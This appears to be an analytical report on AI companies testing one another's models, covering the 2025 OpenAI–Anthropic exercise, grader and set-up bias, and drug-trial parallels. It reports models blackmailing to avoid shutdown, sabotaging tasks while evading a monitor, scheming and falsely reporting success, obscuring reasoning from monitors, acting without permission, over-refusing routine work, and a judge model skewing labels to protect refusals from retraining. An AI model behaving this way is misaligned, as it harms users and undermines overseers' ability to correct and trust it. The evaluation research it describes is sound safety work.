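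Anthropic's change drew the most attention. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) called it one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. One of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". But OpenAI had added its exception for rivals' releases ten months earlier, so Anthropic can't have started the trend alone. METR's original proposal in 2023 had already suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

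According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's old promise to pause had also begun to harm testing. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the abilities that would trigger one. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he doesn't believe such a policy will make any frontier lab slow down significantly on its own, since some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. If he is right, companies will copy or keep only the safety practices that don't threaten their competitive position.

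### Which properties of a test rivalry can improve

Rivalry is most likely to improve coverage. Anyone can read a system card to see whether a company tested for hacking or biological weapons, and a rival can add a missing category without slowing down much. Rivalry can also make reporting somewhat more candid. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic publishes good risk reports and other companies commit to producing them, comparison will push the others to make theirs good too, though he says the pressure depends on how worried people are about AI. But readers can't compare results that companies leave out of their reports.

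Rivalry can also make companies act on a bad test result if customers would notice the fault, as when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies have weakened their promises to pause, which suggests that this pressure fades when acting would mean falling behind. The pressure also does little to get tests finished before a launch, because companies set launch dates in response to their rivals.

The hardest properties of a test for outsiders to see are elicitation, meaning how well the testers bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and whether the test still measures the real risk when the model suspects it is being tested. There has been some progress. In 2025 the institute urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without their safeguards, and in 2026 it credited all three leading companies with testing such versions. But an examiner who tries harder to bring out dangerous abilities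 usually gets a more alarming score, so a customer or reviewer who compares two published scores may prefer the company that ran the weaker test. To tell a safer model from a weaker test, somebody has to run the tests again with comparable skill, and much of that skill is inside competing labs.

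## How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran a selection of their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's account. OpenAI (2025) published its own under nearly the same title.

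### The terms

Each company tested only models that the other already sold. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer straight away, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can do either. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

Both companies ran their tests through the public programming interface (API) that software developers pay to use. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models, because the filters would have blocked parts of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add further instructions and filters. The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how to use either company's models.

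GPT-5 was not yet available, and Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. Anthropic also dropped every test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI was able to read Opus 4's reasoning, and its report quotes long passages of it.

Neither company aimed for a precise ranking. Both used their existing tools nearly unchanged, and each knew its own models much better than the other's. OpenAI warned readers against "sweeping claims".

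### What Anthropic found

Most of Anthropic's effort went into an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 without its usual refusals. It played the user in long simulated conversations and invented the setting, such as a company's files. Researchers gave it 250 seed prompts, each describing a situation to explore. An ordinary copy of Opus 4 then scored every conversation for traits such as flattery or willingness to help with a crime. The final scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The grader couldn't see which model it was grading, except in rare cases where the model named itself. The researchers also read transcripts.

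The scores depend heavily on what the auditor looked for. Bowman and colleagues call the set of seed prompts fairly arbitrary and say the absolute scores have no meaning. But clear gaps between models generally matched differences the researchers could see in the transcripts.

One of those gaps was in the models' willingness to help with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with plainly harmful requests, including ones about drugs, weapons and attacks, when the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) encouraged cooperation. In most cases the auditor only had to ask, though sometimes it had to try several times or offer a flimsy excuse. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 played a financial adviser and proposed moving a cautious 68-year-old widow's savings into risky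 products that would have roughly tripled the firm's fees. It then helped write a reassuring explanation for her.

Anthropic's verdict on o4-mini is less clear. The report's opening summary groups it with o3 as aligned as well as Claude or better overall. The detailed findings group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's list of main findings, which says these three "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". The summary alone therefore gives too favorable an impression of o4-mini.

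The auditor also found sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. The model usually suggested at first that the user seek help, then gave in after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. A test that grades one answer at a time would probably have missed this. Anthropic's summary says that every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy, which seems to mean that o3 was sycophantic less often. The report describes an o3 conversation in which a simulated cancer patient's suspicions about a doctor grew into a murder conspiracy, and o3 endorsed them throughout.

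o3 also refused harmless requests more often than the others. It had high scores for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The requests it turned down were often routine cybersecurity work. Since the conversations were extreme cases by design, neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users would meet a refusal.

All the models occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. In one test, GPT-4.1 played the controller of a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists to expose how much more water the luxury hotels got than the slums. The auditor had planted a list of press contacts where the model would find it shortly before, so the test is better evidence that the model would take such an opportunity than that it would look for one.

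Anthropic ran three further sets of tests. One used hand-written fictional scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to do harm, such as blackmailing somebody or leaking documents. GPT-4.1 misbehaved about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. The researchers had to alter the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so the results for those two can't be compared with the other models' results. In the altered scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Comparisons are also limited because Anthropic designed the scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that every model will do such things under some prompts, not as a measure of which model is worse.

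In SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage, a model does an ordinary task while secretly trying to carry out a harmful one, and a second model watches for sabotage. The Claude models succeeded without being caught much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to ability, because the Claude models were also better at the ordinary tasks. The test also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most. Losing that reasoning makes a model worse at sabotage, so this flaw may have made OpenAI's models look safer than they are. After allowing for general ability, o4-mini was better at sabotage than expected and o3 was worse.

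In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 followed a simple instruction to investigate other models for worrying behaviour. It ran 50 investigations of each model, each lasting about a hundred turns and half an hour. It mostly found pretexts, such as fiction or teaching, that got a model to give out harmful information. OpenAI's models complied somewhat more readily overall, and o3 did no better than the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured many short exchanges, while the main auditor held long ones, so o3's good record may depend partly on the kind of conversation.

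Anthropic concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". It was somewhat worried about misuse and sycophancy in every model but o3.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested four areas. It began with the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority in which a model should obey built-in rules, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. In one test, the developer's instructions contain a secret password and a user tries to talk the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored the maximum of 1.000. On a harder version with secret phrases, the Claude models equalled or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini, but they still had some odd failures. In one case, Opus 4 recognised a request as a trick, explained that it would not fall for it, and printed the password in the explanation.

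In a related test, a user presses the model over several turns to break a rule the developer has set. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3. OpenAI's human testers developed these conversations by probing particular OpenAI models, and the company replayed them unchanged to the others. The conversations target weaknesses in OpenAI's models and could easily miss Claude's, so OpenAI had expected Claude to do well. The scoring was also too literal in places. When the developer's rule was to speak only in poems and a simulated user described a friend's severe allergic reaction, every model dropped the poetry and gave first-aid advice. The test counted this as a failure, though OpenAI agreed the models had done the right thing.

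To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 disguises, such as a translation or a set of distracting instructions. An automatic grader rated the harmfulness of each answer, and the published score measures how well a model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the errors by hand and concluded that the grader caused most of this difference. For example, when a simulated landlord asked for help turning away certain tenants, the grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria that apply equally to every applicant.

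Grader errors can change this score a lot because it is based only on the worst 10% of answers. Sixty questions in 20 versions make about 1,200 attempts, so the score depends on about 120 answers. If a model gave no harmful answers but the grader wrongly marked 1% of its answers as completely harmful, those 12 answers would all be among the worst 120 and would lower the score from 1.0 to 0.9. The weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was too large for grader errors to explain. Claude's real weakness was harmful questions phrased as questions about history, which o3 resisted better.

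A gentler jailbreak test told the model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away answers. Simulated users then tried to persuade it to give the answers. o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off all did very well. Sonnet 4 in that mode also beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. Far-fetched stories, such as a prize for tutor of the month, worked on none of the models. The most effective message was a calm one from somebody claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson, which failed on only one model.

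OpenAI's models accept a separate type of message for the developer's instructions. When OpenAI used it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI based the comparison on the ordinary system message, which may have made its own models look weaker than they would be in a finished product.

In two tests of hallucination, the invention of false facts, the models were asked about real people and hard-to-find facts without being able to look anything up. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They rarely invented anything about people, mainly because they rarely answered. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about people as they did, but also more false ones, and GPT-4o did best on that test. On the factual questions, both Claude models declined about a third of those about history, but Opus 4 declined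 62% of those about music and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Of the music questions they answered, Opus 4 got half right and Sonnet 4 a quarter.

OpenAI's data only weakly support its view that the refusals showed Claude was aware of its own uncertainty. A model that skips the questions it is least sure of should be right more often on the rest. But Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers as o3, which nearly always answered. Either Claude knew fewer of the facts, or it was not very good at picking the questions to skip. All of the models do extremely well on these questions if they can search the web, so the results matter mainly for products without search.

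Each company found that the other's models refused too much. These findings don't conflict, because Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests, while OpenAI mostly counted times a model said it didn't know. But a customer who read only one report would have got the wrong idea of which company's models were more reluctant to answer.

OpenAI's last tests were for scheming, which covers lying, deliberate underperformance, and reaching a goal in ways that defeat the user's purpose. OpenAI and Apollo Research had built 13 simulated jobs that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that the tool would give a much better result. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and can falsely report success. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and averaged the scheming rates. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 with reasoning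 on and o4-mini schemed most, and Opus 4 schemed less with reasoning off.

OpenAI also counted the jobs in which a model never schemed. A count of zero in 100 runs doesn't rule out scheming, since a model that schemes 3% of the time would still get that result about one time in twenty. OpenAI had developed nearly all of the jobs by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, which should have put its models at a disadvantage, but it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

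When o3 planned to cheat, it usually said so plainly in its written reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words that suggest lying, even while it was working out how to avoid admitting what it had done. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would therefore have caught o3 more easily than Opus 4. Anthropic's own tests could not have shown this difference because they had to do without private reasoning.

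Where the two companies' tests overlapped, the results mostly agreed. Both companies found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the easiest to misuse, and both got worrying results for o4-mini on covert misbehaviour. This agreement is the best evidence the exercise produced, because the two teams used different tests and graders. The misuse finding mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already reported in its system cards, that the two GPT models were easier to jailbreak.

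### How reliable the tests were

Both companies said that their scenarios were artificial and gave no estimate of how often such behaviour would happen in real use. The models sometimes suspected that they were being tested. In one of OpenAI's impossible programming tasks, o3 wrote that it was probably facing a "honeypot", a trap set to see whether it would cheat, and decided to report the problem. Opus 4 also suspected a test in one run. OpenAI could see these suspicions because it could read the models' reasoning. Anthropic couldn't read o3's reasoning, so it had no direct way to check whether o3 behaved well in its tests because it recognised that they were tests. This is a large gap because o3's good behaviour was Anthropic's main favourable finding about OpenAI.

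Each company relaxed the outer filters on its models, which let the other test them harder than an ordinary customer could, but Anthropic's tools worked better with Claude than with OpenAI's models. Its auditor set-up wrote tool use into the text of the conversation, in a format built for Claude, instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 clearly got the format wrong in about 6% of transcripts, and in a higher share of the conversations where they tried to use a tool. Typically they announced that they were using a tool and then ended their turn without doing so. Bowman and colleagues blame their own set-up for these errors. They think the errors make the tests of deception and self-preservation harder to interpret but matter little for the findings on misuse and sycophancy, which seems right because those tests need few tools. They published no scores for deception because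 the auditor often failed to stage the scenarios properly and the grader lost track of what had happened.

Anthropic also ran the Claude models without extended reasoning in its auditor tests, whereas o3 always reasons. It's unclear which way this skewed the finding that o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude, because reasoning made Opus 4 worse in two of OpenAI's tests.

The exercise covered tendencies and safeguards much better than dangerous abilities. Only SHADE-Arena measured what a model was capable of doing. Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 gave detailed answers to dangerous questions, but it did not try to determine whether anyone could have used them to cause harm. Testing by a competitor did bring in different concerns, though. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and of strange, quasi-spiritual conversations covered areas that OpenAI does not prioritize.

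Both reports were more candid than most system cards and included results that favored the other company's models. Anthropic wrote that o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own best models, and that Claude was more capable of sabotage. OpenAI ranked Claude first on some of the instruction hierarchy tests. Neither company could easily hide a bad result about its own models, because the other company had it. But each company chose which of its in-house tests to run, and outsiders can't see which ones it left out or what those would have shown.

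The results came too late to affect the release of any model in the exercise. GPT-4o had been on sale for more than a year. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 weeks earlier and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, so both companies had begun to replace the tested models. Anthropic wrote that further major surprises were unlikely because the models had been in use for some time, but that evidence was available only after the public had been exposed to the risk. The findings could still have helped with the next models, but neither company said whether the results had reached the people preparing GPT-5.

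### What changed afterwards

Neither company was required to act on what the other found. The reports mention no pass mark, no deadline for fixing problems and no follow-up tests to check the fixes.

Both companies reported improvements, but these are hard to attribute to the exercise. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse, the areas where Anthropic had found problems. It also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it attributed part of the progress on misuse to its own new training method. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy compared with Opus 4. It had also changed its system prompts in the weeks before publication, which it expected to reduce sycophancy for many users. It didn't say that OpenAI's results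 had prompted either change. Anthropic also said that later Claude models made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but it had published those tests itself before the reports came out.

The exercise most clearly benefited the tests themselves. Anthropic said that running its tools on unfamiliar models had shown it many ways to improve those tools, and the tool-use errors are one example. OpenAI re-examined some of its own tests and concluded that shared software and common standards would make the next round easier. It named the American and British government institutes as the kind of organisation that could provide them. OpenAI also valued the outside confirmation that its reasoning models were generally the safest, though reasoning models had no consistent advantage in its own scheming tests.

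The two companies had different views on repeating the exercise. OpenAI called it critical that labs keep holding one another accountable. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in models its staff don't know well. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. Anthropic's release of Petri that October fits this approach, but the company was already preparing to publish its tools during the exercise.

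### The exchange that did not follow

No frontier labs appear to have published another exchange of this kind by early December 2026. Techzine (2025) reported that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access shortly after the 2025 tests, in a dispute over terms of use that both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of tests, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models, according to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

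Accounts of what happened to the deal differ. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a report that the companies had got as far as formal contracts before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account better, but that account is secondhand.

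The reported terms would have made testing mandatory, which it wasn't in 2025. Testing would still have come after release, so it would not have covered the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face. The terms also included no duty to act on the results. None of the four outside evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 was a competing lab, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

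## Whether a competitor can be a fair examiner

OpenAI avoided two problems by choosing evaluators that sell no competing model. A rival may not want to be fair, because another company's bad result can win it customers. Even a rival that wants to be fair may fail, because it built its tests around its own models. The resulting distortion, called set-up bias, can come from the scenarios, the tools or the grader.

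### Scenarios tuned to the examiner's models

In June 2025 Anthropic published a test of 16 models, its own and those of rivals including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's model therefore tied for the worst of these five results, but The Decoder noted that Anthropic had tailored the scenarios to its own models.

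Researchers usually find such scenarios by writing a situation, running a model through it, reading the transcript and adjusting the details until something goes wrong. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up study of models from six developers. They warn that a low rate of misbehavior for one model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. If this kind of tuning distorted the 2025 comparison, it probably made Claude look worse.

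A single blackmail rate can mislead. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had rates of 9% and 1%, but on a version of the scenario that Anthropic had altered for them. Comparing those figures with Claude's 96% would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's reasoning models had behaved far better on the same test. Bowman and colleagues add that models which avoided the intended misbehaviour often misbehaved in another way. For instance, o3 made up facts that served its own ends, which a count of blackmail attempts leaves out.

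Outsiders have since found that small changes in wording affect the results too. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes a re-run of the scenario on seven smaller models. Google's Gemma 3 12B blackmailed 28% of the time, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 3%. Another model, Ministral 8B, had a rate of 18%, which rose when three lines were added to the instructions telling it to use all available information, including personal information.

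It is hard to predict which model the tuning will hurt. In one of the 2026 scenarios, a model working in an AI lab objects to an experiment it was told to run. Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11, which fits the idea that tuning matters. But Opus 4.5 interfered in only 8 runs, always openly, while Opus 4.6 interfered in 13. In another scenario, developed mainly on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a founder covers up a payment to himself. Opus 4.5 tampered with the company's records in 2 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20 and Grok 4.3 in 19.

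The bias can also change direction over time. If a company trains its newer models with its own tests in mind, a scenario that was once unusually hard for its models may become unusually easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. Its perfect score was therefore at least partly due to recognising the test. Rivals can study the scenarios too, since Anthropic published them, but the company that wrote a test has usually had the most time to work on it.

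### Tools that suit one company's models

In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI's models sometimes failed to use tools because Anthropic had built the tool format for Claude. Anthropic had a similar problem with Petri, its open-source testing program. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B often got the tool format wrong when Anthropic accessed them through the reseller OpenRouter.

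These errors can make a rival look better or worse. If a clumsy set-up prevents a model from sending email, the model can't leak a document that way, so a dangerous model can look safe. A clumsy set-up can also make a competent model look erratic. An examiner who sees only the scores can't tell which has happened.

Anthropic designed Petri to follow conversation rules that most companies' interfaces accept, though this means getting less out of each interface. The examiner also has to choose settings. For the comparison in *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran its own models and OpenAI's without extended reasoning, hoping to see a wider range of behaviour. Both companies' models got the same treatment, but the models may behave differently for a customer who turns reasoning on.

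### AI judges and their own families

Large tests produce too many transcripts for people to read, so companies have a model grade them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preference bias as a judge's systematic tendency to favour or disfavour its own output. This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore separates out the harmful cases, such as when a judge picks its own long, wrong answer over a short, correct one.

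Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. Researchers found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose grading relies heavily on judgement. Grading was most vulnerable to this bias on subjective questions, such as when to refer somebody to emergency care.

Figures from the software company Tessl show why a single gap between two judges' scores can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 gave its own work 96.5 points, while GPT-5.5 gave the same work 89.2, a gap of 7.3. But Opus also gave GPT-5.5's work 92.3, while GPT-5.5 gave itself 88.4. So 3.9 points of the gap come from Opus scoring higher in general, and only 3.4 could be favouritism. Even those might arise because GPT-5.5 marks itself down. Both judges ranked Opus first, Opus by 4.2 points and GPT-5.5 by 0.8. These data come from one vendor, but any outsider can do the same calculation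 for any pair of judges.

Anthropic tried to offset favouritism by using judges from several companies. In its first Petri comparison, two Anthropic models, two OpenAI models and one Google model each served as both investigator and judge. Every pairing of investigator and judge covered 111 scenarios, which produced 2,775 scores for each of the 14 models tested. Anthropic found "slight evidence" that some judges favoured models from their own family.

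Averaging over a mixed panel reduces this bias without removing it, and puts companies with no judge on the panel at a disadvantage. Suppose every judge favours its own model family by 5 points out of 100. With that panel, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would each gain 2 points on average and Google's 1, while models from xAI and Moonshot would gain nothing. Petri 2.0 had one judge from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. However, Anthropic's researchers also read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done, which the lack of an xAI judge doesn't explain. Google had a judge on the first panel, but its Gemini 2.5 Pro still got the highest score for unprompted deception.

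Hiding the names of the models, as Anthropic did in the 2025 exchange, helps only if the bias depends on names. Lynch and colleagues found a bias that depends on values. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping with mass surveillance. The judges only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers also told the judges in the prompt that transcripts with this label would be used to train such behaviour out of future models.

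Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%. It had evidently been protecting refusals because it approved of them. A stricter definition of compliance cut its errors to 6.7%, mostly because it then declined to give a label.

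This doesn't show that Claude is a worse judge in general. The transcripts came from Claude and concerned matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, and the researchers did not search as hard for topics that would sway GPT or Gemini. But a company that grades a rival with its own model may apply its own idea of good behaviour, even if the grading is blind.

### Who came out best

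Anthropic's rankings have moved in its favour since June 2025, when Opus 4 tied for the worst of the headline results. In October, its technical post on Petri described Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as roughly tied for the strongest safety profile. Anthropic's public announcement called Sonnet 4.5 the "lowest-risk frontier model" on the overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Both statements fit the data, and the announcement warned that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to consider whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Still, a customer who read only the announcement would see a clearer winner than the technical post described.

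In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared first place. In the cover-up scenario that summer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash never tampered with a record, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so once in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge for these counts, so Claude's good results there can't be due to a Claude grader.

Claude may have improved, or Anthropic's tests may have come to suit it. Outsiders can check some of this by reading the public 2026 transcripts, running Petri with judges they choose, or writing new scenarios without consulting any lab. If Claude's lead shrank on new scenarios but held on Anthropic's, set-up bias would be the likely reason.

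### What happened when drug makers tested rival drugs

The best evidence on motive comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for trials that compare their product with a competitor's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of them, and 30 of these could be rated from their abstracts. The researchers masked the drugs' names and doses, and two physicians who didn't know the sponsors judged which drug each abstract favoured. The abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30 trials, or 90%. If each drug had had an even chance, the sponsor's drug would be favoured in at least 27 of 30 trials less than once in 200,000 tries.

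Trials comparing Eli Lilly's olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone contradicted one another. Olanzapine won all five trials that Lilly funded, and risperidone won three of the four that Janssen funded, according to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*.

Heres and colleagues found mostly subtle choices, each of which a sponsor could defend, and didn't conclude that the companies had cheated. Trials run by competitors allowed risperidone doses of up to 12 milligrams a day, although evidence from the mid-1990s put the best range at 4 to 8 and showed that higher doses caused more side effects without more benefit. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, below its most effective dose of 20. Some reports described the sponsor's favourable results in detail and gave the unfavourable ones a brief sentence at the end. The researchers acknowledge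 that proving any single choice decided a trial would require running it again.

A company may also choose a question whose answer it already knows. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, a trial that compares weight gain with that from a drug known to cause a lot will be accurate and will favour the company.

The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and devices reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. Standard quality checks would not have caught this bias. The sponsored studies did no worse on most of them, such as how they assigned patients to groups, and did better at blinding, which means keeping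 people from knowing who got which treatment.

AI testing has counterparts to each of these choices. The wrong dose resembles a tool format that a rival's model handles badly, and a one-sided abstract resembles an announcement that presents a near-tie as a win. The comparison is imperfect because a drug trial exists largely to sell the drug, while Anthropic opened its 2025 study with a scenario in which its own model did badly. But sponsored trials also had advantages that a good rival tester would share. Heres and colleagues praise the sponsored trials' methods and their researchers' detailed knowledge of the drugs, and note that the independent trials in the review were often too small, with 9 to 113 patients in each group.

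### Tests across a national border

Governments also have a stake in the competition over AI. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported that software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI.

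The developer Eric Hartford objected that the report was political and had found no backdoors or spyware in the models. The comparison also had problems. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can run its models without outer filters, whereas most of the American models were available only through their makers' own services. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims made by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. That is useful to know, but a test built around one government's claims will find the most fault with models from that country.

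None of this makes the security findings wrong. Because the weights are public, a sceptic in any country can repeat the jailbreak tests on the same model, which is impossible with most American products.

### When a hostile examiner is useful

An examiner who wants to find fault is useful for some purposes. If a rival publishes a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the rival's motive doesn't matter to anyone who can run the prompt and see the answer.

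A clean report is more convincing from a hostile examiner than from a friendly one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. A friendly examiner finds an existing flaw 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A hostile examiner finds it 90% of the time but wrongly reports one in 40% of sound models. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to 41% if it comes from the friendly examiner and to 14% if it comes from the hostile one. However, if the hostile examiner reports a flaw, there is still a 31% chance that the model is sound, whereas a flaw reported by the friendly examiner is certain to exist.

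A company testing a rival's model has an incentive to find faults, which can lead to false alarms. These do less damage if the method is open, since others can identify them. The same incentive means that a favorable result deserves extra weight, such as Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own best models. However, a company that expects to be tested in return may be tempted to go easy.

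Openness works slowly, however. One day after Lilly's researchers reported in 1996 that its drug olanzapine had beaten Janssen's risperidone on some measures, Janssen publicly criticised the trial's methods and announced that it would run its own, according to Psychiatric Times' *Olanzapine Versus Risperidone Rematch*. Janssen's results, reported in 1998, favoured risperidone. The rivals had exposed possible faults in each other's work, but doctors still had two conflicting answers about which drug was better, each from the company that sold the favoured drug.

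### Making a rival's test checkable

The simplest remedy is to let the tested company say how its product should be used. Heres and colleagues suggested that drug companies ask a competitor for the right dose of its drug. An AI company could likewise ask a rival which tool format and reasoning settings it recommends, and publish any objections beside the results. OpenAI and Anthropic did part of this in 2025 when they showed each other their findings before publication. Settling the set-up before the test would be better, because it could have prevented the tool errors instead of just explaining them.

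Medical researchers are also expected to register a trial and name its main outcome in advance, so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. Anthropic's reports on its tests of rivals describe no such plan. A plan like this would suit the exploratory part of the work badly, because that part looks for failures nobody expected. But once researchers have found a scenario, they could fix its details, name the main score in advance, and run it on models they didn't use to develop it. Lynch and colleagues call for fixed, shared versions of such scenarios that favour no developer.

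Shared tools have made the most progress. UK AISI built its own testing software on top of Petri to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see its results as neutral. The latest version can also test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in normal use, which reduces the advantage of the company that built the test. But Anthropic wrote the original scenarios, so the change of owner doesn't make the contents neutral, and models from companies that study the scenarios closely may learn to pass.

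Repeat tests by a neutral party would deal with bias from both motive and set-up, but there have been few. The re-run of the blackmail scenario covered small models, not the ones Anthropic had ranked. Repeating a whole comparison takes money, the other companies' cooperation if the test needs their outer filters relaxed, and a tester who knows how to bring out the best and worst in every model. The tested company can't be that tester for its own model, and a rival needs supervision, so an outside body with access to all the models would have to run the test.

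## Whether competitors will keep testing each other

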